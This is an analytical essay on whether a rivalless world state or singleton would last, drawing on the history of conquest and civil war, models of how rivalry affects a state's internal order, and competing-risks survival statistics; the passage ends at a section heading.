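Outside powers kept overthrowing governments after they had largely stopped annexing countries. The Soviet Union installed a more obedient government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Fazal attributes this to the norm against conquest, which forbids taking territory but does much less to prevent regime change.

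Some of the danger from rivals therefore shifted from the state to its government. The fall in the conquest rate from 0.36% to 0.03% a year overstates how much safer governments became from foreigners. Zaire's government, for example, fell to rebels but might have survived if Rwanda had not backed them.

Three other changes make the internal trends hard to interpret. The number of states roughly tripled, so coups would have tripled even if each country's risk had stayed the same. At a 2% annual risk per country, 65 states would have 1.3 coups a year and 195 would have 3.9.

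Decolonisation also changed how researchers classify rebellions. The Center for Systemic Peace groups wars of independence from a colonial power with wars between states, but it counts a similar rebellion against the newly independent government a few years later as a civil war. The rise in civil war therefore includes some conflict that would previously have been grouped with wars between states.

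The Cold War prolonged some internal conflicts and suppressed others. In Angola the Soviet Union and Cuba supported the government while the United States and South Africa supported the rebels, which helped both sides keep fighting. Elsewhere foreign aid kept unpopular rulers in power. When Cold War aid stopped, the civil wars in Mozambique and El Salvador ended within a few years, but the governments of Ethiopia and Somalia collapsed.

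Rivals became more restrained after 1945, but they did not disappear. Most states still had armed neighbours and kept armies to defend against them, and those armies carried out most of the coups. The period is fairly good evidence that conquest can decline by nine-tenths without causing many more states to break up. It is much weaker evidence about a singleton, whose provinces would have no foreign enemy to fear and whose government could not call in Russian or Nigerian aircraft during a mutiny.

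## Models of what rivalry does to a state's internal order

Rivals give a state's people a reason to stay united and pay taxes, but they also drain its treasury, arm its rebels and make its generals powerful. The subtraction argument overstates a singleton's safety if rivals strengthen a state's internal order on balance, and understates it if they weaken that order. Most work on this question is theory and computer modelling, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

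### How rivals hold a state together

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that conflict with outsiders draws a group together and makes it accept stronger leadership. A complete victory could therefore harm the winners by removing the enemy that united them. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), Lewis Coser developed Simmel's argument into a set of propositions and added that a threat unites people only if they already have something in common and think the danger concerns them all. Otherwise it may divide them further. The Inca's subject peoples, for example, joined the Spanish against their own rulers.

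War can also leave lasting institutions. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up European history as "war made the state, and the state made war". A king who wanted a bigger army needed more money, so he hired tax collectors, counted his subjects and bargained with taxpayers. The offices he created also helped him keep order in peacetime. In *War and Strong States, Peace and Weak States?* (1996), the political scientist Michael Desch predicted that states would lose cohesion when outside threats fade, and that deeply divided states would be in most danger.

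The European evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because rulers who failed to raise money tended to lose their wars and their states. The survivors would look well organised even if war had not strengthened any state. Latin America also had many wars, but Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that they left its governments with debts and few new institutions. War probably strengthens a state only where the ruler already has some means of taxing people.

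The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain how threats affect secession. In their basic model, a government has a fixed cost *k*, which a country of size *s* shares among its people, so each pays *k*/*s*. But people in a larger country live further, on average, from the policies they would like. If their preferences are spread evenly and the government sits in the middle, the average distance is *s*/4. With a cost of *c* per unit of distance, the total cost per person is

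*k*/*s* + *cs*/4,

which is lowest when *s* = 2√(*k*/*c*). Defence is a large part of the fixed cost when neighbours are dangerous. If it made up three-quarters of *k* and the danger vanished, the cheapest size for a country would fall by half. In a later article, *War, Peace, and the Size of Countries* (2005), Alesina and Spolaore found that more secure international borders could lead countries to break up and cause a larger number of local conflicts.

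The economist Robin Hanson has a different worry, that a world government could keep getting worse because it would have no competitors. He argues that large organisations, like old software, accumulate rules and quick fixes that depend on one another, until they are very hard to change. A firm or state in this condition usually loses to a younger competitor.

Levine and Modica expect small territories that geography protects from conflict to have a wider range of institutions, both efficient and inefficient, because competition removes fewer of them. Bad institutions may survive longer there, but so may good ones that would have lost a war. Hanson's argument is strongest if a singleton imposes the same rules everywhere. If its provinces could try different policies and copy the ones that worked, it would keep some of the benefits of competition.

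### How rivals weaken a state

In the seventeenth century the Spanish monarchy ruled several kingdoms, each with its own laws and taxes. Its chief minister, Olivares, wanted all of them to supply money and soldiers for its wars. Spain went to war with France in 1635, and the troops it quartered in Catalonia helped provoke a revolt there in 1640. The rebels put themselves under French protection. When the crown called on Portuguese nobles to help put down the Catalans, a group of them proclaimed their own king instead, in December. Spain recovered Barcelona in 1652 but never recovered Portugal. Rivalry with France increased the burden on the kingdoms and gave the Catalan rebels an ally.

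Rivals can also lead a state to give one general too much power. In 960 the Later Zhou, a dynasty ruling northern China, sent its army under Zhao Kuangyin to meet a reported invasion from the north. Soon after leaving the capital, his soldiers proclaimed him emperor, and he returned to take the throne from a child emperor. As the first Song emperor, he removed his leading generals from their commands so that none could do the same to him. Many historians think this policy made the Song safer from coups but weaker against its northern neighbours.

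A state's rival can decide a rebellion by helping the rebels, but giving that help can also weaken the rival. The army that defeated the British in the last major battle of the American Revolution included 11,000 American and 8,000 French soldiers (Levine and Modica 2022, *Survival of the Weakest*), and a French fleet supported it. France then struggled to pay its war debts, which helped bring on its own revolution in 1789.

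A state without rivals would face no such invasion scares or foreign fleets, and would have much less reason to keep a large army under one commander. It would see these benefits fairly quickly, while the loss of unity or of the ability to raise taxes that Simmel and Desch feared could take generations.

### Bennett's simulation and Turchin's paired empires

Bennett's simulation of 3,000 years of Old World history includes both conquest and civil war. It divides the map into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres and advances two years at a time. A farming state goes through these stages:

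1. **Population growth.** The population of each region grows by up to 1.35% a year and levels off as it nears the number of people the land can feed. The model reserves 5% of that capacity for a warrior elite, and nobody moves between the warriors and the farmers.
2. **Annexation.** A state can attack up to 45% of its border regions in each step. It annexes a region if it can send 20% more warriors there than the defender can. The winner loses 10% of the warriors it sends and the loser 80%.
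3. **Limits to expansion.** An army gets weaker the further it is from the state's single supply depot. Expansion stops at deserts, mountains, stronger neighbours or the distance at which the state can no longer supply enough warriors.
4. **Elite growth.** The warriors keep multiplying, although the state is gaining no more land to support them.
5. **Civil war.** When the warriors in any one region reach 85% of the number it can support, the state splits at random into two. Each half gets its own depot, and they can attack each other under the same rules as any other states.

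Across 32 runs with the standard settings, about 30% of states ended by splitting and neighbours annexed the rest.

In the model, all of the largest empires split, but this result follows largely from the assumptions. A state much larger than its neighbours is hard to annex, and nomads can only raid and extort, so little can end a giant empire before its warriors reach the threshold at which it splits. The model would produce the same pattern even if large empires in history were not especially prone to civil war.

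The length of the wait also comes mainly from two settings. If the warriors start at a fraction *x* of the number the land can support and grow at a rate *r*, ignoring war and migration, they reach 85% after

(1/*r*) × ln[(0.85/0.15) × (1 − *x*)/*x*] years.

At 1.35% growth a year, this takes about 470 years starting from 1% and 210 years starting from 25%. Bennett reports about 500 years for the first states, which start with few people, and about 200 for later states, which start with more. Halving the growth rate would double these lifespans.

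Annexing new land can delay a split if warriors move there from the crowded centre. But Bennett had to keep this migration below 0.01% a year to match the historical number of states. He infers that staying near the centre mattered to elites. This is plausible, since most wealth and favours were there, but a different threshold or growth rate might also produce the same number of states.

Bennett's results explain 73% of the variation in the locations of large states over the whole 3,000 years. He also compares the number, size and duration of states with historical data. None of these comparisons tests how states ended, so the good match on location does little to confirm the 30%.

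The model includes nomads because of a theory by Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. In *A Theory for Formation of Large Empires* (2009), Turchin noticed that large farming empires often arose opposite large nomadic confederations, as Han China did opposite the Xiongnu. He argued that nomadic raids forced farmers to cooperate and form larger states, and that the wealth of those states gave nomads a reason to unite into larger confederations.

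Bennett models this as a contest in supplying armies. A farming state can at first support 1.1 warriors per supply officer over each 100 kilometres. Nomads with horse cavalry have an effective figure of 1.4, and confederations have one of up to 2.1. A state that faces a more efficient enemy gradually improves, so it can hold more territory. When Bennett removed the nomads, very large empires did not form. When he replaced them with a slow improvement shared by all states, the map filled with fairly large states of equal strength, and none became dominant.

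This supports Turchin's claim that strong enemies helped to create large states, but it is little evidence about whether a large state needs an enemy to survive. Farming states that form in a civil war inherit their predecessor's efficiency. The threshold for civil war is always 85%, so an enemy at the border does not make the warriors more loyal. The simulation therefore leaves out Simmel's mechanism. Wars can still postpone the next civil war, because they kill warriors and leave more land for the survivors.

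### Levine and Modica on outsiders

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica start from the idea that victory makes further victories easier. A state that takes a province gains people and money, and its opponent loses them, so one state should eventually control the whole region, which they call hegemony. Outsiders whom the hegemon cannot easily attack, such as seafarers or mountain peoples, make hegemony less stable.

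In Levine and Modica's simplest model, two societies compete for a fixed number of provinces, and at most one changes hands at a time. The risk of losing a province depends on the ratio

(*A* + the ruler's strength) / (*A* + the challenger's strength),

where *A* is the strength of the outsiders. A society's strength is the amount of land it holds multiplied by its power per unit of land. Below a certain ratio, the ruler has a substantial risk of losing a province. Above it, the risk falls exponentially.

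The numbers in the table are invented. The hegemon has a strength of 10, and the challenger has a strength of zero because it has no land. The annual risk of losing a first province is 20% up to a ratio of 4, and each additional point above 4 divides the risk by ten.

| Strength of outsiders | Ratio | Annual risk | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 20% | 5 years |
| 2.5 | 5 | 2% | 50 years |
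| 2 | 6 | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 1 | 11 | 0.000002% | 50 million years |

A small fall in the strength of outsiders can therefore make a hegemony far more durable. With no outsiders, the ratio becomes infinite and the hegemony never loses a province. This follows from the assumption that a challenger without land has no strength of its own. But a palace guard or a provincial army can overthrow a government without first holding territory, and neither fits easily into the model.

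The model also gives a reason to doubt Desch's argument that states weaken when they lose their rivals. Its officials build up the state's power chiefly to collect taxes and live off them, so they would want an army and a tax office even if nobody threatened the country.

As historical support, Levine and Modica cite long periods of rule by one state. By their count, Persia was under such rule for 84% of 1,201 years, compared with Egypt's 87%. They attribute the two major exceptions, India and continental Europe after the fall of Rome, to outsiders. Central Asia had about 5% of India's population, while Scandinavia had about 5% of continental Europe's and England about 8%. Mongolia, by comparison, had less than 0.5% of China's.

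But Egypt and Persia are favourable examples. Across China, India and Europe, weighted by population, hegemony prevailed only about 37% of the time in the two millennia before the Industrial Revolution, according to Levine and Modica's chapter in Bisin and Federico's *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021). The percentages also measure how long a region had a hegemon, even if the hegemon changed. China counts as continuously hegemonic from 1279 to 1911, although three dynasties ruled it in turn.

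Population is a rough measure of how dangerous outsiders are. The Mongols were few compared with the Chinese, but they conquered all of China. England is also a doubtful outsider, since its kings held land in France for centuries. The 2021 chapter concedes that describing England as an outsider is not completely correct.

The same chapter predicts that most revolts against a hegemony fail quickly and a few last for years before failing, until one succeeds very fast. The Qing dynasty fits this pattern well, having survived repeated rebellions after 1839, one of which lasted 15 years, before falling in less than a year in 1911. Several decades of fighting among warlords, Nationalists and Communists followed. One well-chosen example is weak support for a general theory, but if the pattern is common, a long series of failed revolts would be poor evidence that a state is safe.

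### Who would defend a benign hegemony

In their 2022 article, Levine and Modica divide each society into a commercial elite and a military elite. The military elite takes a lot of money from the commercial elite in an "extractive" society and less in an "inclusive" one. In an extractive hegemony, the ruling country's military elite decides how hard to defend a conquered province, and it has a strong reason to fight because it collects the money from that province. In an inclusive hegemony, the ruling country's commercial elite decides, and it has no reason to fight because it pays the same amount at home whether or not the province leaves. The province's own elite, however, has a good reason to revolt.

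Inclusive hegemonies therefore collapse quickly in this model. When outsiders are weak, an extractive hegemony usually forms. When outsiders are strong, several states coexist, and these can be inclusive if cannon or other siege weapons have made fortifications ineffective.

This prediction is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a benign singleton, but it assumes that elites fight only for the money they would gain or lose in the current period. People might also defend an inclusive order because they fear war or value their rights. A guardian would defend it to protect humanity, even without collecting anything from the provinces.

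Levine and Modica compare their predictions with 15 historical periods in India, China and Europe, and 14 of them fit. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, which was united although outsiders were strong. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because Levine and Modica classified outsiders and fortifications as strong or weak knowing the outcomes. Several of the periods are also consecutive, with the same region and classification, and merging these leaves ten. Levine and Modica add that the model no longer applies after the sixteenth century, when European states could attack other regions from safe bases.

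Unlike the simplest model, this one gives rebels some chance of success even when there are no outsiders. Outside help makes a rebel victory more likely and may also prolong the fighting. Levine and Modica (2017) found in *Intervention and Peace* that intervention is an important source of prolonged conflicts. According to their handbook chapter, wars without intervention usually end in victory for one side within four or five years. Civil wars under a singleton might therefore be rarer and shorter than those of the past, but the government could still lose one.

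### Factions in a state without rivals

In *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, Lawson and Oak (2018) model a single state without rivals, whose factions play a repeated game. Each faction starts a round with the same resources. Factions that cooperate pool their resources and divide the pool according to their political power. A faction that defects keeps its own resources but incurs a penalty for rebelling. Power then shifts towards the factions that obtained more, and defectors gain some extra power.

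The main example has 11 factions, so each contributes 9.1% of the total. The penalty for defecting is 2%. A weak faction therefore does better to defect once its share of the pool falls below 7.1%.

One departure can cause others. Suppose a faction with 7% of the power leaves. It had been putting in more than it took out, so every remaining faction now receives about 2% less than before. A faction that had been getting 7.2% now gets just over 7.0% and leaves too. That reduces the share of a faction with 7.3% to just under 7.0%, so it leaves as well. After enough factions have left, their power evens out and they begin to cooperate again.

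In Lawson and Oak's model, the state is least stable when its leading faction is most powerful, because the other factions' shares are then smallest. A leader could therefore look strongest shortly before a collapse. The pattern held when Lawson and Oak added moderate amounts of chance, gave the factions unequal resources or placed them at different distances from the capital. But they did not test it on historical data, and they chose their examples, from Egypt to Russia, because the cases seemed to fit.

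Collapse is inevitable in the model because power always becomes more unequal during cooperation. Lawson and Oak acknowledge that real leaders can crush a rebellious faction early or limit their own share so that the others have less reason to leave.

Rivalry can raise or lower the penalty for defecting. If a dangerous neighbour made defecting riskier and raised the penalty to 4%, a faction would stay until its share fell to 5.1%. If the neighbour instead helped rebels and cut the penalty to 1%, the faction would leave once its share fell to 8.1%. Removing the neighbour would return the threshold to 7.1% in either case, making the state less stable in the first and more stable in the second.

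### Tainter on collapse and conquest

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, laws and public works. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually people gain so little from the arrangement that breaking away becomes attractive.

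Tainter claims that such a society collapses only where no neighbour is strong enough to absorb it. The western Roman Empire broke up into smaller and simpler kingdoms because no other great power could replace it. The Byzantine Empire had powerful neighbours and lost territory to them as it weakened. Several equal rivals can also collapse together. Each has to keep spending on defence because the others do, even when the returns are poor, until all are exhausted and none can take over the rest. Tainter gives the Maya cities as an example.

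If he is right, registers record a great deal of internal breakdown as conquest. Suppose that states fail from within at a rate of 0.3% a year, and that outsiders conquer healthy ones at 0.2% a year. Suppose also that neighbours absorb 80% of the failing states before they fall apart. A register would show conquest at 0.44% a year and internal breakdown at 0.06%. Under the subtraction argument, only the 0.06% would remain without rivals, giving a mean life of about 1,700 years. But without neighbours the failing states would still fail, at 0.3% a year, so the true mean life would be about 330 years.

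Tainter's rule is too strict. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, although neighbouring Kenya had a working government and army. Neighbours must be willing as well as able to take over a failed state, and since 1945 they have seldom been willing. The weaker claim that neighbours often take over states which would have broken down anyway is much more plausible, though historians would have to establish how often this happened.

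Neighbours also limit the damage when a state fails, because a conquered people often keeps its towns, trade and tax offices under a new ruler. If a singleton failed, nobody outside could step in to govern.

### When the last rival disappears

The models make very different predictions about a state that loses its last rival:

| | What happens next | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
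| Simmel, Coser, Tilly, Desch and Turchin | Unity and the ability to raise taxes decline, especially in divided societies | Whether institutions created for war outlast the threat |
| Alesina and Spolaore | Provinces have more to gain by leaving | Whether they would need to defend themselves against the centre |
| Hanson | Institutions decay, and no competitor replaces them | Little competition between provinces |
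| Bennett | The elite keeps growing until the state splits | A fixed rate of growth and a fixed threshold for civil war |
| Levine and Modica, simplest model | The state keeps all its territory | Challengers without land have no strength |
| Levine and Modica, 2022 model | An extractive hegemony, with revolts less likely to succeed | Elites fight only for money |
| Lawson and Oak | The state collapses and re-forms repeatedly | Cooperation always makes power more unequal |
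| Tainter | Any serious failure becomes a full collapse | Nobody outside can take over or help |

The least believable prediction is that a state without rivals keeps all its territory. Qin China lost its provinces within a few years to rebels who needed no foreign help.

Bennett's model also gives a reason to doubt the arithmetic of the subtraction argument. Suppose that every state splits at the age of 200 unless a neighbour annexes it first, and that the annual risk of annexation is constant. If that risk is about 0.6%, then 30% of states reach 200 and the mean life is 116 years. Without rivals, every state would last 200 years, or 1.7 times that mean. Subtracting the 70% of endings due to annexation would instead give an average of 388 years, or 3.3 times the mean.

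Real elites do not follow such a regular schedule, but any internal pressure that builds up with age would reduce the gain in the same way. Such pressure would also make a singleton's early years misleading. Rebels would lose their foreign allies as soon as the last rival was gone, while oversized elites and decaying institutions might take centuries to bring the state down. A singleton would therefore probably look safest in its first few generations, apart from the danger from recently defeated enemies.

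## What survival statistics can say about removing a cause

The models differ on what happens to a state's internal hazard when its last rival disappears. Statisticians who study human mortality have a very similar problem. They want to know how long people would live if nobody died of heart disease, but they cannot observe when cancer would have killed someone who died of heart disease. The methods for this problem are called competing risks analysis. They apply when several causes could end a life and researchers observe only the first one that does.

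### Hazards, incidence and the cause-deleted life table

A cause-specific hazard is the probability that one particular cause will end a state in the next year, given that the state has survived until now. Let *c*(*t*) be the hazard of conquest at age *t* and *b*(*t*) the hazard of internal breakdown. The two add up to the total hazard, and the chance of surviving to age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*c*(*u*) + *b*(*u*)] d*u*).

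The cumulative incidence of breakdown is the chance that a state has broken down by age *t* in a world where conquest can also end it:

*I*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *b*(*u*) *S*(*u*) d*u*.

A state can break down at age *u* only if it still exists then, so the formula multiplies the breakdown hazard at each age by the chance of surviving to that age, and adds up the results. The incidence of breakdown therefore also depends on the risk of conquest, which lowers the chance of surviving to each age.

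The invented state has a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, with 0.3 points from conquest and 0.2 from breakdown. Within 500 years, 55% of such states fall to conquest, 37% break down and 8% survive. If conquest stopped and nothing else changed, 63% would break down. The hazard of breakdown would still be 0.2% a year, but more states would last long enough to break down. A historian who counted only endings might mistake this increase for hazard substitution. Testing for substitution requires a rate per state per year, as in the comparison of dissolutions before and after 1945.

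A cause-deleted life table sets the hazard of one cause to zero, leaves the others as they were and recalculates survival. Without conquest, the chance of reaching age *t* becomes

*N*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *b*(*u*) d*u*).

Suppose 1,000 of the invented states start a century together. Conquest ends 236 of them, 157 break down and 607 survive. Without conquest, more than 157 would break down, because some of the 236 conquered states would have broken down later in the century. If conquest's share of the hazard is constant, the survival rate without conquest is the original survival rate raised to the power of breakdown's share. Here 0.607 to the power of 0.4 is 0.819, so 181 states would break down.

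The subtraction argument is a cause-deleted life table with constant hazards. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies the method to ten Latin American countries, describes the result as "a counterfactual exercise and not an epidemiological forecast". *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* gives one reason for caution. Body weight, smoking and diet affect both breast cancer and heart disease, so the risk of dying from other causes might change if breast cancer disappeared.

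### What separate hazards revealed about cabinets

Estimating the hazard from each cause separately can help even when no cause is removed. Political scientists once disagreed about whether a cabinet in a parliamentary democracy becomes more likely to fall the longer it stays in office. Paul Warwick found that it does, while James Alt and Gary King found that the hazard stays constant.

Diermeier and Stevenson (1999), in *Cabinet survival and competing risks*, separated cabinets that were replaced without an election from those that ended when parliament was dissolved for a new election. The hazard of dissolution rose over the life of the government, while the hazard of replacement was flat. The factors that helped explain replacements failed to explain dissolutions. Their later study of 15 countries, *Cabinet Terminations and Critical Events* (2000), gave qualified support to a bargaining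 theory in which early elections become more likely as the next compulsory one approaches, while the risk of replacement stays flat or falls.

Researchers would need to separate the hazards in MOROS in the same way to learn whether conquest or breakdown makes states more fragile as they age. But separate hazards would still not show how long cabinets would last if nobody could call an early election. Some parties that now leave a coalition by forcing an election might replace the prime minister instead, which would raise the hazard of replacement.

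### Why the records cannot show independence

Statisticians often imagine that each individual has a potential survival time for every cause of death. A state might have one date on which a neighbour would conquer it and another on which it would break down. Records show only the earlier date. The causes are independent if knowing one date would not help a researcher predict the other.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that no number of records of age and cause of death can establish that the causes are independent. For any pattern of ages and causes of death, even one produced by heavily dependent causes, there is a set of independent survival times that would produce exactly the same pattern. Tsiatis constructed these times by dividing the rate of deaths from each cause at each age by the share of individuals still alive, then using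 the resulting cause-specific hazards in the formula for independent causes.

A register of the invented states would show a hazard of 0.5% a year, with conquest causing 60% of the endings. The same register could fit any of three cases, which differ in how long the states would last without conquest. If every conquered state would have broken down a week later anyway, the mean life would still be 200 years. If the conquered states were as fragile as the rest, it would be 500 years. If they would never have broken down, 60% of the states would last forever.

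Tsiatis also gives a numerical example, in which an animal has a constant hazard of 0.1 per unit of time from one cause and 0.2 from the other when either acts alone. Animals that would escape one cause for a long time tend to meet the other early. With only the first cause present, 45% would survive to age 8, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 24% if the dependence is fairly weak and about 2% if it is stronger.

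In this example, assuming that the causes are independent makes removing one look less useful than it is. The same would happen with states if conquerors preferred rich, well-governed countries that would otherwise have lasted a long time. If the same weakness exposes a state to both conquest and internal breakdown, assuming independence makes removing one cause look more useful than it is.

### How far the records limit the answer

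Records can still rule out some answers. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004) use a simple example to explain the limits that the statistician A. V. Peterson derived in 1976. Suppose that by age 60, 15% of people have died of heart disease and 10% of cancer. If cancer had been the only danger, between 75% and 90% would have survived to 60. The figure can't be higher than 90% because 10% died of cancer, or lower than 75% because that many survived both diseases. Where it falls in that range depends on how many of the 15% who died of heart disease would otherwise have died of cancer by 60.

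With conquest removed as a cause of death, a state's chance of surviving to time *t* must lie between *S*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) plus the cumulative incidence of conquest by that time. The table gives the limits for the invented states.

| Chance of lasting without conquest | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| If the causes are independent | 82% | 37% | 13.5% |
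| Highest possible | 84% | 63% | 60% |

The width of the range equals the share of states that conquest has already ended, so the problem is serious for registers of states but hardly matters for lists of rulers. If 70% of state deaths are conquests, as in Fazal's article, then when half of the states have died, between 50% and 85% would have survived without conquest. If foreigners remove only 5% of dictators, as in Svolik's data, the range at the same point is 50% to 53%.

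Only some of the survival curves between Peterson's limits are possible, and *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) works out which. The main extra condition is that the cumulative number of hidden breakdowns, those that would have happened to states after their conquest, cannot fall over time. In one of the paper's examples, where the lifetime without the other cause has a constant hazard, Peterson's limits allow a mean lifetime from 1 to 7.38 units, but the extra condition fixes it at 1.

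Their treatment of constant hazards bears on the subtraction argument. If the recorded hazards of conquest and breakdown are both constant, and the hazard of breakdown would also be constant without conquest, then the hazard of breakdown without conquest must be at least as high as the recorded one and lower than the total. For the invented states, this means between 0.2% and 0.5% a year. This is because very few states have fallen to conquest in the first years, so the recorded 0.2% is almost the full rate of breakdown at that age. Any breakdowns hidden by conquest can only add to that rate, and a constant hazard cannot fall later to compensate.

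So 500 years is the longest mean life that these records allow on that assumption, and the most optimistic case is the one in which the two causes are independent. A singleton could have a longer mean life only if its hazard of breakdown fell with age, or if the absence of rivals changed the hazard itself. These limits do not cover the second possibility, because potential survival times treat the date of breakdown as fixed in advance. A state that never had a rival would have had different taxes, armies and rebels, and so would have broken down at a different time.

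### Cancer and heart disease

In 1971 President Richard Nixon declared war on cancer. Many people judged the war a failure because the age-adjusted death rate from cancer barely changed, from 198.7 per 100,000 Americans in 1973 to 198.6 in 2000. But deaths from diseases of the heart and blood vessels had fallen steeply, which left more people alive to die of cancer, and those people may have been more prone to it. Among Americans under 20, who rarely die of heart and blood vessel diseases, cancer mortality had fallen by more than half.

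Honoré and Lleras-Muney used deaths between the ages of 45 and 80 in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 to find out how much progress did not appear in the raw figures. Peterson's limits were too wide to show whether survival from cancer had improved or worsened. They therefore assumed that between two years, everyone's potential time until death from cancer changed by one common factor, and everyone's potential time until death from cardiovascular disease by another.

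They then tested pairs of factors by computer, counting a pair as possible if some joint distribution of the two times, however strongly dependent, would reproduce the recorded deaths in both years. The possible pairs lay very close together, with a typical range of about 0.003. From 1970 to 2000 the time until death from cancer grew by about 10% for men and 15% to 20% for women. Under the usual assumption that the causes are independent, the same calculation gave 6% for white men, 9% for white women and 2% for black men and women, so that assumption understated the progress by about 40% for white men and about 80% for black men.

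Most of this precision came from the assumption about common factors. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney let cardiovascular disease change in any way, the range for cancer typically ran from about 0.5 to 2.3, meaning that the time until death could have halved, more than doubled, or changed by any amount in between. Only one of the 12 ranges ruled out no change.

The decline of conquest after 1945 resembles the decline of cardiovascular disease, and a historian with data on the causes of state death before and after 1945 could use the same method to study breakdowns. The historian would have to assume that the post-war world lengthened every state's potential time until breakdown by the same factor, which is hard to believe of states as different as Costa Rica and Zaire. Because there are only a few hundred state deaths to study, chance would also widen the ranges considerably.

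Assuming that the causes of death were independent made little difference to the results for cardiovascular disease but a large difference to those for cancer. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that the bias from this assumption is potentially largest for the smallest causes, because the bigger causes remove so many people first. In the registers of states since 1816, breakdown caused fewer state deaths than conquest, so the registers are a worse guide to the risk of breakdown, the only one of the two that a singleton would still face.

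Information about individual states could narrow the range. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, established conditions under which measured characteristics overcome Tsiatis's result. The conditions are demanding, since the characteristics must be able to change the hazards over an extremely wide range. It would be more practical to look for something that changes the danger of conquest but has no direct effect on a state's internal order. Drought would be unsuitable, because it can cause both nomad invasions and famine. A succession war in a rival state might be suitable, since it makes an invasion less likely for a few years regardless of the neighboring state's condition. If the neighbor's hazard of breakdown rose during those years, it would be doubtful that the two hazards are independent. A pause of a few years would still be little evidence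 of how a state develops when it has never had a rival.

### Frailty

A weakness that raises a state's risk of both conquest and breakdown, called frailty, makes the two causes dependent across a population even if they are independent within each state. Suppose that half of all new states are frail, with a yearly hazard of 0.5% from conquest and 0.35% from breakdown, and the other half are sturdy, with hazards of 0.1% and 0.05%. The average hazards among new states are again 0.3% and 0.2%.

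After 200 years, only 20% of the surviving states are frail, and the survivors' average hazard of breakdown is 0.11%. Without conquest, 35% of the survivors would be frail, and their average hazard would be 0.16%. The average hazard at that age would be over 40% higher because conquest would no longer remove frail states early, even though no state had become weaker.

This is a second way in which removing conquest can look like hazard substitution, and comparing rates per state does not reveal it. Lemke found that state death persisted in the developing world after 1945, and this may explain some of that persistence. In the nineteenth century, Zaire would probably have been conquered early on.

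Frailty also distorts survival estimates made by deleting conquest from the records. In the example, 32% of states would last 1,000 years without conquest, but applying the cause-deleted formula to the recorded breakdown hazard gives 45%, because the records at older ages come mostly from sturdy states.

Research on human ageing offers one way to look for a shared weakness. In *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, Sorci and Faivre (2026) compared how fast death rates rise with age in 12 rich countries. Death rates from infections as a whole rose more slowly with age than those from cancer or cardiovascular disease. But rates for infectious and non-infectious diseases of the same organ, such as the lungs, rose at a similar pace. They suggest that the body's declining ability to repair the organ matters more than what damaged it.

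They also contrast infection with predation. A predator usually kills its prey at once or fails, while the outcome of an infection depends on the patient's condition. Some conquests are more like predation and others more like infection. The Manchu conquest of the Ming was clearly more like infection, since the Manchus had raided northern China for years but took Beijing only after rebels had overthrown the dynasty there. If coded data showed that the hazards of conquest and breakdown rise at the same pace as states age, it would be more plausible that both reflect a common loss of resilience. Tsiatis's result means, however, that data on the ages at which states died and the causes of their deaths could not prove this alone.

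Recording the condition of states while they still exist would give better evidence. Tsiatis quotes the statistician Chin Long Chiang's question of whether people with heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. A researcher could similarly compare how often neighbours conquer states in years with a succession war and in years without one. This requires data on quiet years as well as crises, and CrisisDB does not cover quiet years.

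### Four answers for the same state

The next table shows how the invented state would fare without rivals under four assumptions, with the original hazard in the first row for comparison.

| | Hazard | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest included | 0.5% a year | 200 years | 0.7% |
| No conquest, independent causes | 0.2% a year | 500 years | 13.5% |
| No conquest, but half the conquests had only forestalled an imminent breakdown | 0.35% a year | 286 years | 3.0% |
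| No conquest, and the internal hazard doubles without rivals | 0.4% a year | 250 years | 1.8% |
| No conquest, and rivalry had caused half the internal hazard | 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 37% |

The third row adds half of the conquest hazard, 0.15 points, to the 0.2% from breakdown. Tsiatis had this kind of dependence in mind, and it stays within Bedford and Meilijson's limits. In the last two rows, the absence of rivals changes the state itself. The internal hazard might double if Simmel and Desch are right that outside threats hold states together, and it might halve if rivals mostly arm rebels and exhaust treasuries.

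The mean lifespans in the last four rows differ by a factor of four, but the chances of lasting 1,000 years differ by a factor of 20. Small disagreements about the hazard therefore lead to large disagreements about the chance of survival over the periods that matter for a guardian.

The assumptions can also combine. If half the conquests had forestalled a breakdown and the internal hazard then doubled to 0.7% a year, the state would last 143 years on average, less than it did with rivals. There is no historical evidence that this pessimistic combination is the right one, but no register of dates and causes could rule it out.

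### The ceiling on what removing conquest can do

Even if causes are independent and hazards are constant, removing conquest multiplies the mean life of states by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is conquest's share of state deaths. This factor is very large only when *s* is very close to one.

A state with a constant annual hazard *h* has an even chance of lasting 10,000 years if exp(−10,000*h*) = 0.5, which makes *h* about 0.007%. For removing conquest to lower the hazard from 0.5% to that level, conquest would have to account for 98.6% of it. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the share would have to be 99.8%. The upper estimate from the registers is 79%, which would leave a chance of about one in 36,000.

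No existing dataset could establish that conquest accounts for as many as 98.6% of state deaths. Even if every recorded death were a conquest, it would take about 215 of them to bring the 95% confidence limit on the share of internal breakdown below 1.4%. Fazal's article has 50 deaths, and 15 of them were non-violent. So if a singleton is to last for tens of thousands of years, it will have to be mostly because something lowers its internal hazard.

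### If the hazard falls with age

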